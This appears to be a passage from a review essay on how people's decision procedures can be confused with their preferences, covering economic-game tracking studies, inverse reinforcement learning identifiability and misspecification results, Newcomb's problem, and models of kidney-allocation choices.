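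They solved this by letting the running total start closer to one threshold. If a person has no preference on a particular choice and her total starts at 0.25, with the selfish threshold at +1 and the generous one at −1, she chooses selfishly 62.5% of the time. If a deadline moves the thresholds to +0.5 and −0.5, she chooses selfishly 75% of the time from the same starting point.

A head start, like the order of looking in the gaze model, is a setting within a shared procedure. But it favours an option before the person has seen any numbers, so it can't explain why choices depend on which payoff a computer makes her open first. Teoh and colleagues also found that removing the head start from their gaze model didn't make it worse at predicting how people's generosity changed, though its predictions under the short deadline became slightly less accurate. The head start and the order of looking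 may well both affect choices.

Chen and colleagues allowed for both in one model and used choices and response times to estimate how much later one payoff began to count than the other. They then estimated the same delay from the path of the mouse, by finding when each payoff first detectably affected its direction. The two estimates correlated at 0.76. Students for whom the other player's payoff counted earlier were much more generous in a separate set of choices.

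One weakness of the mouse measure is that a payoff with a large influence will become detectable sooner even if both payoffs start to count at the same moment. The researchers answer that the delay helped to explain choices even after they had accounted for the weights, and that their model can recover weights, delays and head starts separately from simulated data. This makes it more plausible that the order in which payoffs start to count is distinct from how much someone cares about each one.

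By the model's estimates, the other player's payoff affected the decision first for 86 of the 117 students, whereas the dictators in the eye-tracking experiment tended to look at their own payoff first. The games may explain this difference. In Chen and colleagues' games, the two options differed by at most 10 points for the student but by up to 62 for the other player, so the other player's payoffs were often more informative.

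### The order depends on the game

Which payoff a person looks at first may depend on the game rather than being a fixed trait. Teoh and Hutcherson (2022), in *The Games We Play*, randomly assigned 304 people to a dictator game or a version of the ultimatum game in which a partner could veto their choice and leave both with nothing. In the larger of their two experiments, time pressure made dictators more likely to look at their own payoff first and made ultimatum players more likely to look at their partner's first. Even a selfish player has good reason to check the partner's payoff when the partner can veto the deal, so the order in which she looks can change without any change in what she wants.

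The second of these shifts has not held up. In the 2025 experiment, which had 100 people in each game, time pressure made people more likely to look first at their own payoffs in both games, though the effect was smaller in the ultimatum game. Teoh, Cho and Hutcherson had also used a short questionnaire to measure how much each person would give up for others. Generous dictators were more likely than selfish ones to open the other player's payoff first, under either deadline. In the ultimatum game, this link appeared only under time pressure. The order in which people look at payoffs seems to depend on both the person and the game, which again suggests that it is an adjustable setting.

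A person who never looks at the other player's payoff, however much time she has, would be using a different procedure. Hertwig and colleagues' selfish tree describes such a person. The 2025 experiment seems to contain hardly anyone like her, since dictators saw both payoffs on 94% of choices under the long deadline. But the dictators could not answer for the first 1.5 seconds, so they may have opened the second box simply because they had nothing else to do.

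The researchers also excluded 239 of the 439 people they recruited, under rules they had set in advance. Of those excluded, 61 had given the same answer more than 90% of the time, and 51 had often chosen without opening either box. Many were probably careless, but both rules would also exclude someone who always takes the equal split and so has no need to open the boxes. The experiment therefore can't show how common that sort of procedure is.

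### Two systems from twenty offers

Wei, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive process underlying ultimatum game*, claim a larger split, between an automatic system that favours fairness and a controlled system that favours money. They showed 101 responders 20 ways of dividing 30 yuan. In ten, the responder got at least as much as the proposer, so both systems should favour accepting. In the other ten, she got less, so the automatic system should favour rejecting and the controlled system should favour accepting.

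If A is the contribution of the automatic system and C that of the controlled one, and the two operate independently, then

- probability of accepting a favourable offer = A + C − A · C
- probability of rejecting an unfavourable offer = A · (1 − C)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives C, and dividing the second by 1 − C gives A. On average, people accepted 93% of favourable offers and 50% of unfavourable ones. Someone with those rates would have a C of 0.43 and an A of 0.88.

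These estimates come entirely from choices, and A, the supposed contribution of fairness, doesn't measure what its name suggests. If a responder accepts all ten favourable offers and rejects one of the ten unfavourable ones, her C is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 and her A is 0.1/0.1 = 1. If another responder accepts all the favourable offers and rejects all ten unfavourable ones, his C is 0 and his A is also 1. The value of A falls below 1 only for people who reject offers that favour them.

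Wei and colleagues found that A and C were uncorrelated (0.01) and took this as evidence for two independent systems. But the formulas also assign an A and a C to someone who uses a single procedure. If Anna weighs every offer and rejects half of the unfavourable ones, she gets an A of 1 and a C of 0.5. People with a higher A answered faster (a correlation of −0.21), and people with a higher C looked at each spot for longer (0.22), but each correlation accounts for less than 5% of the variation.

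The payment rule adds another problem. The researchers told responders that a computer would randomly draw one of the offers they had accepted and pay them for it. Under that rule, a responder who cares only about money should reject low offers, because accepting them makes the computer less likely to draw a high one.

The eye-tracking data are more useful than the two scores. Responders were more likely to accept when they spent relatively more time looking at their own payoff, and each extra shift of gaze between the two payoffs was associated with about 10% lower odds of acceptance. People who reject may do more comparing. However, the analysis did not control for the size of the offer, and people took longer to answer unfavourable offers and rejected them more often. The extra shifts may only show that these offers were harder to decide on. The study gives no good reason to assign fairness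 and self-interest to separate procedures.

*The impact of inequality on social value orientation* (2025) describes an earlier three-person experiment in which people's eye movements between the payoffs differed depending on whether they favoured the largest total, the worst-off player or not falling behind. These differences may not reflect different decision procedures, because people who want different things have reason to compare different numbers even if they then weigh them by the same steps.

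### When refusing costs the proposer nothing

Crosetto and Güth's experiment, in which a refusal cost only the responder money, shows how a few people can strongly affect an average response time. Across all 24 responders, refusals took an average of 673 milliseconds and acceptances 596. About two thirds of this gap, which might suggest that accepting is the intuitive response, comes from four very fast people who accepted practically everything and supplied a quarter of all acceptances. Without them, the averages are 672 and 647.

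Within the remaining gap, two groups of responders showed opposite patterns. Those who refused more often when the proposer had more money to divide were slower to refuse than to accept (702 milliseconds versus 627). Those who refused one-euro offers whatever the total were slower to accept. The evidence for the second group is weaker than it looks, because Crosetto and Güth list eleven people in it but report times for only 955 decisions, about as many as four people would make.

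Crosetto and Güth suggest that the four fast accepters were following a rule they had settled on in advance, which would be a separate procedure from the one other participants used. But they may have used the same procedure as the others and only been leaning towards accepting from the start, in which case they still had to read each offer. A record of where they looked might show whether they did.

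### A link found in one country

Mouse movements are easy to record and easy to overinterpret. Benachour, Medvedev and Zinchenko (2025), in *Mouse-tracking as a tool for investigating strategic behavior in Public Goods Game*, tracked the cursors of 66 people in Switzerland and 50 in Russia as they decided how much to put into a common pot. They sorted people into types by how their contributions varied with the other players' contributions. One type was "conditional cooperators", who give more when others do.

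In the Swiss sample, the types differed in how long and how fast they moved the mouse, and conditional cooperators took longer than people whose own giving peaked when others gave a middling amount. In the Russian sample, neither measure differed between types. The types there differed slightly overall in how far they moved the cursor, but no pair of types differed significantly.

Benachour and colleagues found a link between type and movement only in the Swiss sample, but the link did not differ significantly between the Swiss and Russian samples, so the results don't establish a difference between the countries. The Swiss finding may be a fluke, or the Russian sample may have been too small to show the same link. The analysis also seems to have treated repeated decisions by one person as if they came from different people, which makes chance differences look more reliable than they are.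 Even a solid link would not show whether conditional cooperators go through extra steps or just find the options more evenly matched.

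## What a learner concludes when it assumes the wrong procedure

A learner that is wrong about how someone decides can still predict everything she does. It can also infer wants she doesn't have, occasionally the opposite of her actual ones. Clara, an imaginary responder in the mini-ultimatum game, illustrates several of these possibilities. She rejects an offer only if it is both unfair (she gets less than the proposer) and unkind (she gets less than the proposer's other option would have given her).

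### Two procedures with the same choices

Suppose Clara decides with a tree like those of Hertwig and colleagues. She first asks whether she would get at least as much as the proposer, and accepts if so. If not, she asks whether she would get at least as much as from the other division, and accepts or rejects accordingly. A learner that assumes everyone weighs and adds might instead give acceptance the value

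V = 1 − 0.6 · unfair − 0.6 · unkind

where each variable is 1 if the offer fails that check and 0 otherwise. It predicts that Clara accepts whenever V is positive.

| Offer | What Clara does | V |
|---|---|---|
| Fair and kind | Accepts after the first question | 1 |
| Fair but unkind | Accepts after the first question | 0.4 |
| Unfair but kind | Accepts after the second question | 0.4 |
| Unfair and unkind | Rejects after the second question | −0.2 |

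The sum predicts every answer correctly. Both procedures distinguish only these four kinds of offer, so no further offer in this game could reveal which one Clara uses. A machine that only has to predict her answers will do just as well if it assumes the wrong one. Any two weights below 1 that add up to more than 1 would also work. A weighted sum can imitate any checklist that allows an exit at every question, if it gives each question more weight than all the later ones combined.

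The choice of weights matters when the machine has to do something other than predict acceptances. Suppose it must choose for Clara between an unfair but kind offer and a fair but unkind one. With weights of 0.6 and 0.6, both offers are worth 0.4. With weights of 0.9 and 0.2, which fit her answers equally well, the first is worth 0.1 and the second 0.8. Swapping those two weights reverses the order. Clara may well prefer one of these offers, but the machine can't learn which from her answers, because her tree doesn't rank the offers she accepts.

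Researchers who try to sort people by procedure face the same problem outside bargaining games. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026) studies how people change their beliefs when two models compete to explain a signal. A Bayesian averages the two models' conclusions, weighting each by how well the model fits the signal, while a "best-fit" updater adopts the conclusion of the model that fits better. If one model fits far better than the other, both people end up with nearly the same belief. If the models fit about equally well, the two procedures give different answers, but a small error in judging the fit can lead a best-fit updater to choose the wrong model. The study therefore uses each participant's answers to 27 scenarios, and its statistical model separates errors in judging fit from errors in reporting a belief.

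### A feature the learner leaves out

A second learner models only inequity aversion. It assumes that Clara uses Fehr and Schmidt's formula with some softmax noise, and it ignores the division the proposer did not choose.

Clara receives 800:200 many times. In half of these cases the proposer could have chosen 500:500 instead, and she rejects the offer. In the other half the alternative was 1,000:0, and she accepts. She also accepts every 500:500 offer she receives. To the learner, she seems to accept 800:200 at random half of the time. Under the softmax rule, a person who accepts half of the time must value accepting and rejecting equally, so 200 − 600α = 0 and α is one third. The learner concludes that Clara is indifferent about 800:200, when she actually follows a fixed rule that depends on the alternative.

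The noise parameter λ is harder to estimate. When α is one third, the learner predicts 50% acceptance of 800:200 whatever λ is, and a higher λ always fits the accepted 500:500 offers better, so the data put no upper bound on λ. The table uses λ = 0.02.

| Offer | Division passed over | Clara | Predicted chance that she accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500:500 | 200:800 | Accepts | Over 99.9% |
| 800:200 | 500:500 | Rejects | 50% |
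| 800:200 | 1,000:0 | Accepts | 50% |
| 750:250 | 500:500 | Rejects | 84% |
| 750:250 | 1,000:0 | Accepts | 84% |
| 900:100 | 500:500 | Rejects | 3% |
| 900:100 | 1,000:0 | Accepts | 3% |

The learner's formula values accepting 750:250 at 250 − 500/3, or about 83, and accepting 900:100 at 100 − 800/3, or about −167. So it predicts that Clara will take most 750:250 offers, including the ones she always refuses, and refuse nearly all 900:100 offers, including the ones she always takes. More observations of 800:200 and 500:500 would make these predictions worse by pushing λ up until the learner predicted with certainty that she accepts every 750:250 offer and rejects every 900:100 offer.

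### Missing features and wrong procedures

The second learner makes these errors because it ignores the other division, not because it assumes that Clara weighs and adds. The first learner made the same assumption and got every answer right. A learner that assumed a checklist would also make errors if fairness were the only item on it, since it would have to treat all 800:200 offers alike.

To see what a wrong procedure does by itself, consider a third learner, which knows all four payoffs and weighs the amounts:

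U = own payoff − α · (points behind the proposer) − κ · (points lost compared with the other division)

With an α of 0.1 and a κ of 1, this formula gives the right answer in all seven rows of the table. But if the proposer offers 510:490 when 500:500 was available, the learner values acceptance at 490 − 2 − 10 = 478 and confidently predicts that Clara will accept. She rejects the offer because she would get less than the proposer and less than the equal division would have given her.

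No other weights would fix this. Clara accepts 900:100 when the alternative was 1,000:0, so α must be below one eighth. For her to refuse 510:490, κ must then be above 48. With a κ that large, she would also refuse 500:500 when the proposer could have given her 800, but she accepts it. The learner has all the information Clara uses, but it adds up amounts where she only checks which of two numbers is larger.

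The distinction between the two errors depends partly on how the data are encoded, since the first learner's sum works again if someone replaces the amounts with yes-or-no answers. The distinction is still useful because the errors need different repairs. If a researcher starts recording the unchosen division, Clara's apparently random answers to 800:200 become perfectly predictable. A researcher who has already recorded everything must instead change how the learner combines the information.

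Both errors produce bad predictions, which somebody might notice. Mindermann and Armstrong worry about a mistake that can occur even when every prediction is right.

### Why simplicity may not separate wants from procedures

Mindermann and Armstrong proved that an observer can't determine a person's reward function R from her policy (what she would do in every possible situation), even if the observer also knows how her environment works. Their one-line proof is that for any reward function, there is a planner p that ignores it and still produces the observed policy.

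Tom Everitt and colleagues showed that, whatever a machine does without knowing the reward function, there is some reward function under which it loses at least half as much as it could possibly lose.

Learning theory is full of impossibility results of this sort, and usually a preference for simple explanations makes them harmless. The paper's main claim is that simplicity doesn't help here. It measures the complexity of an explanation as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, known as Kolmogorov complexity. It then considers three degenerate explanations, which in Clara's case would be:

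- She wants nothing at all, and simply follows her rule.
- She wants only to do whatever she in fact does. Each action she would take has a reward of 1, every other action has a reward of 0, and she maximises.
- She hates doing whatever she in fact does, and always picks the action she hates most.

A short program can turn any correct explanation of Clara's behaviour into one of these degenerate explanations. It runs the correct explanation to compute what she does, then adds a few lines to the result. If those lines take at most c bits, each degenerate explanation is at most c bits longer than the simplest correct one.

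The same reasoning produces an even more awkward alternative. For any planner p, define a reversed planner −p that handles each reward function R as p would handle its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R), so someone who wanted the opposite of everything Clara wants, and pursued it exactly backwards, would behave just as she does. Reversing the signs takes only a few bits in either direction, so a learner can't use simplicity to determine whether Clara wants something or wants to avoid it.

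These proofs assume a "reasonable" programming language, one in which the wrapping and reversing take little code. Mindermann and Armstrong concede that someone could design a language in which the correct explanation is just the symbol 0, and that there is no settled definition of a reasonable language.

The proofs also leave open whether the sensible explanation is just as simple as the degenerate ones. Mindermann and Armstrong think it isn't, but they call this a conjecture and argue for it informally. A sensible account of a person would have to include the size of every bias in every situation, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which behaviour is rational, and the same person may change her mind when someone argues with her, so any account contains choices that the behaviour doesn't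 settle. And people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to separate it from what people want.

### How far the argument reaches

The conjecture is the weak point. The informal arguments show that a sensible account of a person would be long, but the conjecture requires it to be longer than the shortest program that generates her behaviour, and her behaviour is complicated too. If her behaviour comes from certain wants and biases, describing them may be the shortest way to describe what she does. The degenerate explanations would then have to contain the sensible one, and would be slightly longer.

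One could also object that the same argument would count against relying on simplicity in physics. A physicist could "explain" the universe by an empty starting state and a law that lists everything that ever happens, but physicists don't give up on simplicity because of this. The comparison is limited, though, because two descriptions of the universe that make the same predictions are equally good for most of a physicist's purposes, whereas a machine acting for Clara would do opposite things depending on whether it had settled on R or −R.

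The reversed explanation is the hardest one for critics to dismiss. Assuming that people usually do better than the worst they could do by their own standards would rule it out, and few people would dispute that assumption. But the learner could not have learned it from any amount of behaviour. Mindermann and Armstrong call such assumptions normative, and point out that people must already share many of them, since they often agree about what somebody else wants. Clara could also say what she wants, but her statements are more behaviour, so the learner needs a further assumption about when people are truthful and know what they want. That assumption may be easier to defend than one about how people play ultimatum games.

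*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) shows how much a learner can infer from a limited assumption. It considers yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Suppose a doctor assigns a loss of c to needless treatment and 1 − c to a missed heart attack. If she decides optimally, she treats whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least c. A doctor who starts treating at 20% therefore regards a missed heart attack as four times as bad as needless treatment. A learner can infer this from the doubtful cases, because if every case were clear-cut, all doctors would treat the same patients, whatever their values of c.

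Laidlaw and Russell prove that a learner can also recover c from some doctors who decide imperfectly. For example, the doctor may ignore one of the test results, as long as she uses the best rule that doesn't depend on it. Under a further technical condition, the learner doesn't need to know which result she ignores.

This is consistent with the impossibility result because it assumes the doctor does the best she can within a limited set of rules. That assumption seems reasonable for a trained professional with a checklist. It is less obviously true of Marc, who refuses any offer that leaves him behind. If his test is just a habit, it may not be the best rule of its kind for getting what he wants.

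### Which wrong assumptions are harmless

Most IRL methods fix the procedure in advance, which removes the ambiguity but leaves open how wrong the assumption can be. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) work out what a learner infers when it has unlimited data but assumes the wrong procedure. They judge the inferred reward function by two standards. The weaker requires it to have the same best course of action as the true reward function, and the stronger requires it to rank all courses of action in the same order.

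A learner that assumes people always choose the best option has no tolerance for error by either standard. The softmax learner, by contrast, meets the weaker standard as long as in every situation people choose their best option more often than any other, however they arrive at that choice. The proof also requires people to take every action at least occasionally, though Skalse and Abate expect most reasonable algorithms to work without this condition.

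By the stronger standard, the softmax learner is robust only to a wrong value of λ. Suppose a diner orders dish A 60% of the time, B 10% and C 30%. She prefers B to C, but B is at the bottom of the menu, where she seldom looks. The learner correctly infers that she likes A best, but it ranks C above B, so it will order C for her instead of B when A is unavailable.

Even the weaker condition can fail when people decide in a hurry. Anna, the dictator who prefers to give up 10 points so that the other player gets 30, does so 77% of the time when she sees both players' payoffs but 23% when she sees only her own. If a deadline keeps her from seeing the other player's payoffs on 60% of these choices, she gives up the points 45% of the time overall. Her most frequent choice is then the one she likes less, and a softmax learner infers that she prefers to keep the points.

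Skalse and Abate (2024) analysed how sensitive IRL is to misspecification. They measured error on a scale from 0, where the inferred and true reward functions rank everything in the same order, to 1, where the order is exactly reversed. They proved that when the assumed procedure makes choice probabilities change smoothly with reward, as the softmax rule does, predicting nearly the right behaviour does not guarantee a small error about preferences.

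The theorem is less alarming than it sounds, because its scale doesn't measure how strong a preference is and so can treat a mistake about a trivial matter as a complete reversal. For example, someone who accepts an offer 51% of the time apparently has a slight preference for accepting it, while someone who accepts it 49% of the time apparently has a slight preference for refusing. Their inferred preferences are opposite even though they behave almost identically, but neither would much mind if a machine got this wrong.

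### Mistakes about time and consequences

Other errors in the same analysis can do people more harm. IRL usually assumes exponential discounting, in which a reward t steps away counts γ^t times as much as the same reward now. Suppose a woman has a γ of 0.90 and considers a plan that brings her a gain of 9,000 now and a loss of 10,000 at the next step. She is indifferent to the plan, because its value to her is 9,000 − 0.90 · 10,000 = 0. A learner that is given the size of the loss but assumes a γ of 0.91 will infer from her indifference that the gain is worth 9,100 to her. If everything else she cares about is worth only a few points, this error of 100 will outweigh it in the learner's recommendations.

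Larger gains and costs that nearly cancel out would produce larger errors, and the general theory does not limit their size. Skalse and Abate could therefore prove that no learner of the standard kinds can guarantee an error below 0.5 on their scale, however close the assumed γ is to the true one. They proved the same for beliefs about what an action will lead to. For instance, a learner that overlooks a selfish proposer's fear of rejection will conclude that she likes equality.

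These are worst cases, and the proofs don't show how common they are. Skalse and Abate suggest that a learner could avoid some of them by considering a narrower range of reward functions, provided the range still includes the true one. They also cite simulations by Chan and colleagues in which assuming a wrong procedure caused large errors about rewards, but the errors shrank as the assumed procedure became more accurate. The discounting result doesn't apply to a dictator game that ends after one choice, because there is no later reward to discount.

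A learner can fail in a new situation even if it has the procedure exactly right. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that the standard methods can't guarantee the right recommendations once actions have different consequences from before. Suppose a diner always orders the surprise dessert, which is cake half of the time and fruit the other half. She may love cake and dislike fruit, or the other way round, because her order depends only on the average of the two. If the restaurant stops serving fruit, the surprise is always cake, so she should keep ordering it in the first case but not in the second. So when preferences fitted in one game fail to predict the same person's choices in another, the first game may not have revealed enough about those preferences.

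Experiments also suggest that people don't discount exponentially. They seem closer to hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward t steps away has a weight of 1/(1 + kt). Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate this with a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the benefits 30. With a k of 1, the whole plan is worth

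−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

at the start, so it beats going home. But after she has paid, the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and going home looks better.

The preferences in this example don't determine what a person will do. Someone who sticks to her plans buys the membership and exercises. Someone who reconsiders at each step buys it and goes home. Someone who foresees that she will reconsider goes home straight away and saves the fee. All three want the same things and discount the future in the same way, but they use different decision procedures.

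A learner that assumes exponential discounting can't explain the second person's behavior. Paying and then going home is worse than just going home under any γ, so if she does this repeatedly, the learner has to conclude that she likes buying gym memberships. Skalse and Abate prove that even when the learner assumes the right kind of discounting, IRL generally can't infer enough about a person's rewards to identify her best course of action.

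### A driver who overlooks the ice

In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) tried standard IRL on a simulated driver with limited attention. The driver crosses a grid with traffic cones, parked cars and patches of ice. It earns 100 points for reaching the goal, loses 10 for hitting a cone, and loses 100 for hitting a parked car, which also ends the trip. Ice carries no penalty of its own, but it makes the car slip sideways 40% of the time.

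Before setting off, the driver picks which objects to keep in mind. Each one takes a little attention, so the driver tends to keep those that matter most for the plan, but it may also be biased towards or against noticing a certain type of object. It then drives as well as possible, as if the objects it kept in mind were the only ones on the road. A driver with a moderate bias against noticing ice will cross a patch that it would otherwise have avoided.

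The researchers simulated 100 trips by such a driver and gave them to a learner that assumed the driver saw everything. They also gave the learner the true rewards and let it add bonuses for driving on ice and for driving on ice between two cones. It could also adjust the discount rate and two kinds of noise. Even the best fit was poor. The original driver crossed two particular patches about equally often, but the fitted driver crossed the first and mostly avoided the second. It also drove more erratically and sometimes never reached the goal.

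This shows only that no combination of those bonuses reproduces the driver's behaviour. It doesn't rule out other reward functions. A learner that could assign a separate reward to every move from every square would do much better, because, as Skalse and Abate note, any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability is a softmax response to some reward function. But that learner would explain the trips by a fondness for particular icy squares, which would help little in predicting what the driver does on another road or after somebody points out the ice.

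Banerjee and colleagues' own method instead takes the driver's rewards as known and estimates the biases in attention. It calculates how probable each observed trip would be given each set of objects the driver might have had in mind, then looks for the biases that make the trips most probable overall.

They tested the method on 1,000 simulated drivers with 125 trips each. It recovered biases about ice and cones well, but was less accurate about parked cars. Overlooking a parked car has such bad consequences that the driver usually takes it into account whatever its bias, so the bias has little effect on its behaviour. In a more realistic simulator using road scenes recorded by Waymo, 80 trips per driver, or about 12 minutes of driving, were enough.

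Banerjee and colleagues have not yet tried the method on human drivers. The method avoids the problem that Mindermann and Armstrong raised, because the researchers supply the rewards. Supplying them is reasonable for driving, where nearly everyone wants to arrive without a crash, but in a dictator game researchers are trying to learn what people want.

### Two people who want the same money

In Newcomb's problem, a person can take box A alone or both boxes A and B. Box B contains $1,000. Box A contains $1,000,000 if an almost perfect predictor has foreseen that she will take box A alone, and is empty otherwise.

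Two people may want only money, and want it equally, yet choose differently because they follow different decision theories. Someone who follows causal decision theory chooses the action with the best effects. The predictor has already either filled box A or left it empty, so taking box B as well adds $1,000 either way, and she takes both. Someone who follows functional decision theory treats her choice as the output of a procedure that the predictor has also worked through. If the procedure outputs "take one box", the predictor will have foreseen it and filled box A, so she takes box A alone.

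*Problems integrating decision theory and inverse reinforcement learning*, an online essay, considers what a simple IRL learner would infer from two people facing Newcomb's problem, one who takes both boxes and one who takes only one. The learner compares actions by their effects, so in practice it assumes causal decision theory. It correctly infers that the person who takes both boxes wants money. The other person appears to have turned down a free $1,000, so the learner infers that she would rather have less money. It has then ruled out her true reward function and kept the exact opposite as a candidate.

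If she could also have walked away with nothing, her choice of box A rules out "less money is better." But "more money is better" still doesn't fit, because a learner of this kind can't explain why she left $1,000 behind.

If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take one box receive $990,000 on average and people who take both receive $11,000. The learner infers that the people who take one box dislike money, even though they end up with most of it. As the essay notes, pointing this out doesn't help, because the learner compares the two actions of a person who is already standing in front of the boxes. The learner can't assume functional decision theory for everybody either, since it would then misread the people who take both.

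Averaging over many ordinary decisions helps if problems like Newcomb's are rare. But a reader's comment on the essay points out that the problem is more general. A learner that doesn't know that people underestimate how long things take will conclude that they enjoy missing deadlines.

People may also change their behaviour once they know about the learner. Someone who would normally take one box might take both if a powerful machine were watching and she expected to be worse off if it misunderstood what she wanted than if she lost the million.

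A one-off prisoner's dilemma can raise the same difficulty without any predictor. With the payoffs that Blanco and colleagues used, but with both players moving at once, cooperating costs a player £3 whatever the other player does, and the other player's cooperation brings her £7. She might think that people who reason as she does will probably choose as she does. If she treats her own choice as evidence about the other player's, and thinks the other player is at least 43 percentage points more likely to cooperate if she cooperates herself, she can cooperate purely for the money. A learner that assumes she treats the other player's move as independent of her own will conclude that she was willing to pay £3 to be fair.

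## Learning each person's decision rules in kidney allocation

A learner could avoid some of these errors by estimating how each person decides as well as what they want. Researchers, several of them at Duke University, have tried this for the moral question of which of two patients should get the only available kidney. They asked people how they would choose, then built a statistical model that could represent some of the rules people described.

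### Twenty interviews

*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 members of the US public. Each participant imagined sitting on a hospital committee that was writing rules for allocating kidneys. They said which facts about a patient should count, then talked through three choices, each between two patients who differed in features such as years of life gained, number of dependents, time on the waiting list and past crimes.

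Half of the interviewees used thresholds or otherwise didn't count each extra unit of a feature equally. Three considered only whether a patient had dependents, not how many. One of them explained that losing a parent is enormous suffering for a child, and that she didn't want to weigh one child's loss against two. Several counted time on the waiting list only once it reached about five years, because the interviewers had told them that people on dialysis live five to ten years on average. Seven ignored differences that seemed small, such as a two-year difference in waiting time.

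People also combined the features in different ways. Eight settled hard choices by a single feature, though not all by the same one. Faced with the same two patients, one person went by years of life gained and another by time on the waiting list. Four gave the patients points, and one of them counted three points for one patient and two for the other, then added that some points weighed more. For two people, a patient's children mattered only if the children, or the patient, were young.

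These accounts come from interviews and may not match what people do when they choose alone. Some interviewees described the policy they would recommend instead of how they had decided. Four changed their minds partway through, including one who had said that a patient's working hours shouldn't matter and then took them into account. When the interviewers showed the interviewees five possible strategies, many picked "give each feature a weight and add them up" as closest to their own, although they could say only which weights were larger.

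Some of the rules are as much preferences as procedures. If someone believes that leaving two children without a parent is no worse than leaving one, treating the number of children as "none or any" describes what she wants. But ignoring a two-year difference to make a hard choice easier is more plausibly part of how she decides.

### One choice under three rules

Suppose patient A has one dependent, would gain 12 years of life and has waited 6 years. Patient B has three dependents, would gain 10 years and has waited 5.

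A linear rule might give 3 points for each dependent and 1 point for each year gained or waited. A threshold rule might give 5 points for having any dependents and treat the years the same way. A counting rule ignores the amounts and picks the patient who is ahead on more features.

| | Linear | Threshold | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A has one dependent | B, by 24 to 21 | A, by 23 to 20 | A, by 2 to 1 |
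| A has no dependents | B, by 24 to 18 | B, by 20 to 18 | A, by 2 to 1 |

Each rule gives a different pair of answers, but a researcher who saw only these answers couldn't identify the rule. A linear rule that gives 1.2 points for each dependent picks A in the first case and B in the second, just as the threshold rule does. To tell the two apart, the researcher would need to see many choices, preferably among patients whose numbers of dependents vary widely.

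### Editing each feature, then adding

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, model a choice in two steps. A person first edits each feature, which means turning its raw value into a score. She might ignore the feature, keep it as it is, apply a threshold or give less and less credit for each extra unit. She then combines the scores:

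P(choose A) = σ( Σᵢ [hᵢ(Aᵢ) − hᵢ(Bᵢ)] )

Here hᵢ is her editing rule for feature i, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns a difference of zero into a probability of 50%. Under the threshold rule above, h for dependents is 0 if a patient has none and 5 if the patient has any. If A has one dependent, A scores 3 points more than B, so with the usual logistic curve she chooses A 95% of the time. An editing rule can also depend on another feature. For example, years of life gained might count only if a patient has no dependents.

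Cousins and colleagues derive this form from a few axioms:

- Complementarity: the order of the patients makes no difference. If she picks A over B 70% of the time, she picks B over A 30% of the time.
- Weak transitivity: how often she picks A over B, and B over C, is enough to work out how often she picks A over C.
- Codomain span: for any patient and any probability between 0 and 1, there is some other possible patient who would produce that probability.
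- Noninteractive compositionality: the effect of changing two features together follows from the effects of changing each one alone.

Complementarity, weak transitivity and codomain span imply that each patient has a single overall score, and that the probability of choosing one patient over another depends only on the difference between their scores. If that probability follows a logistic curve, someone who picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time must pick A over C 88% of the time. Noninteractive compositionality then splits the overall score into one score per feature. A looser version of this axiom lets chosen features change how the others count.

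Several familiar models are special cases. If every editing rule is a straight line and σ is the logistic curve, the result is logistic regression, which is the Bradley-Terry model with linear scores. Using the cumulative normal curve instead gives probit regression. Cousins and colleagues required only that each score never change direction. For example, having more dependents can't count in a patient's favor up to a point and then count against them.

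The axioms also exclude some of the rules that people use. If we add a patient C, with two dependents, 15 years to gain and 4 years of waiting, the counting rule picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. No set of overall scores can produce that cycle. The model also can't represent someone who ignores small differences. If a two-year difference in waiting never matters to her, then one year and three years must have the same score, as must three and five, and so on. Waiting time could then hardly matter to her, however large the difference. Cousins and colleagues say the axioms describe an ideal process and acknowledge that people sometimes violate transitivity and complementarity.

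### How well the model predicts

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) collected the real choices for *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* by giving people 60 comparisons a day on up to ten days. Cousins and colleagues used data from 15 people who saw patients with four features, averaging 383 answers each, and 40 who saw patients with five, averaging 330. They also simulated five decision-makers who followed rules like those from the interviews, with 1,000 comparisons each. They fitted a separate model to a random 70% of each person's answers, tested it on the rest, and repeated this 20 times.

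| Model | 15 people, four features | 40 people, five features | Five simulated decision-makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit, then add | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic regression | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Sequential sampling | 89% | 88% | not run |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Random forest | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

Editing the features improved accuracy by four points over logistic regression for the simulated decision-makers, but by at most one point for real people. Cousins and colleagues also report that the two models had comparable accuracy for each real participant. If many of these people had used thresholds as sharp as the simulated ones, the two models should have differed more in accuracy.

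Such thresholds might be hidden in the data for two reasons. The 15 people saw patients with zero, one or two dependents, and a straight line can't be far off over so small a range. People were also inconsistent. Boerstler and colleagues repeated three comparisons on which their group of 40 people disagreed, and individuals gave their own more usual answer only 86% to 88% of the time. A model that uses only the patients' features can't predict such choices much more accurately than that.

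Cousins and colleagues describe one real participant's fitted rules in detail. The number of dependents and the patient's past drinking mattered most to this person, and past crimes hardly mattered. Going from no dependents to one mattered much more than going from one to two. Years of life gained counted only when a patient had no dependents. This person was much harder to predict than most. The model predicted 78% of their held-out choices, a small gain over the 76% for logistic regression and 70% for a decision tree.

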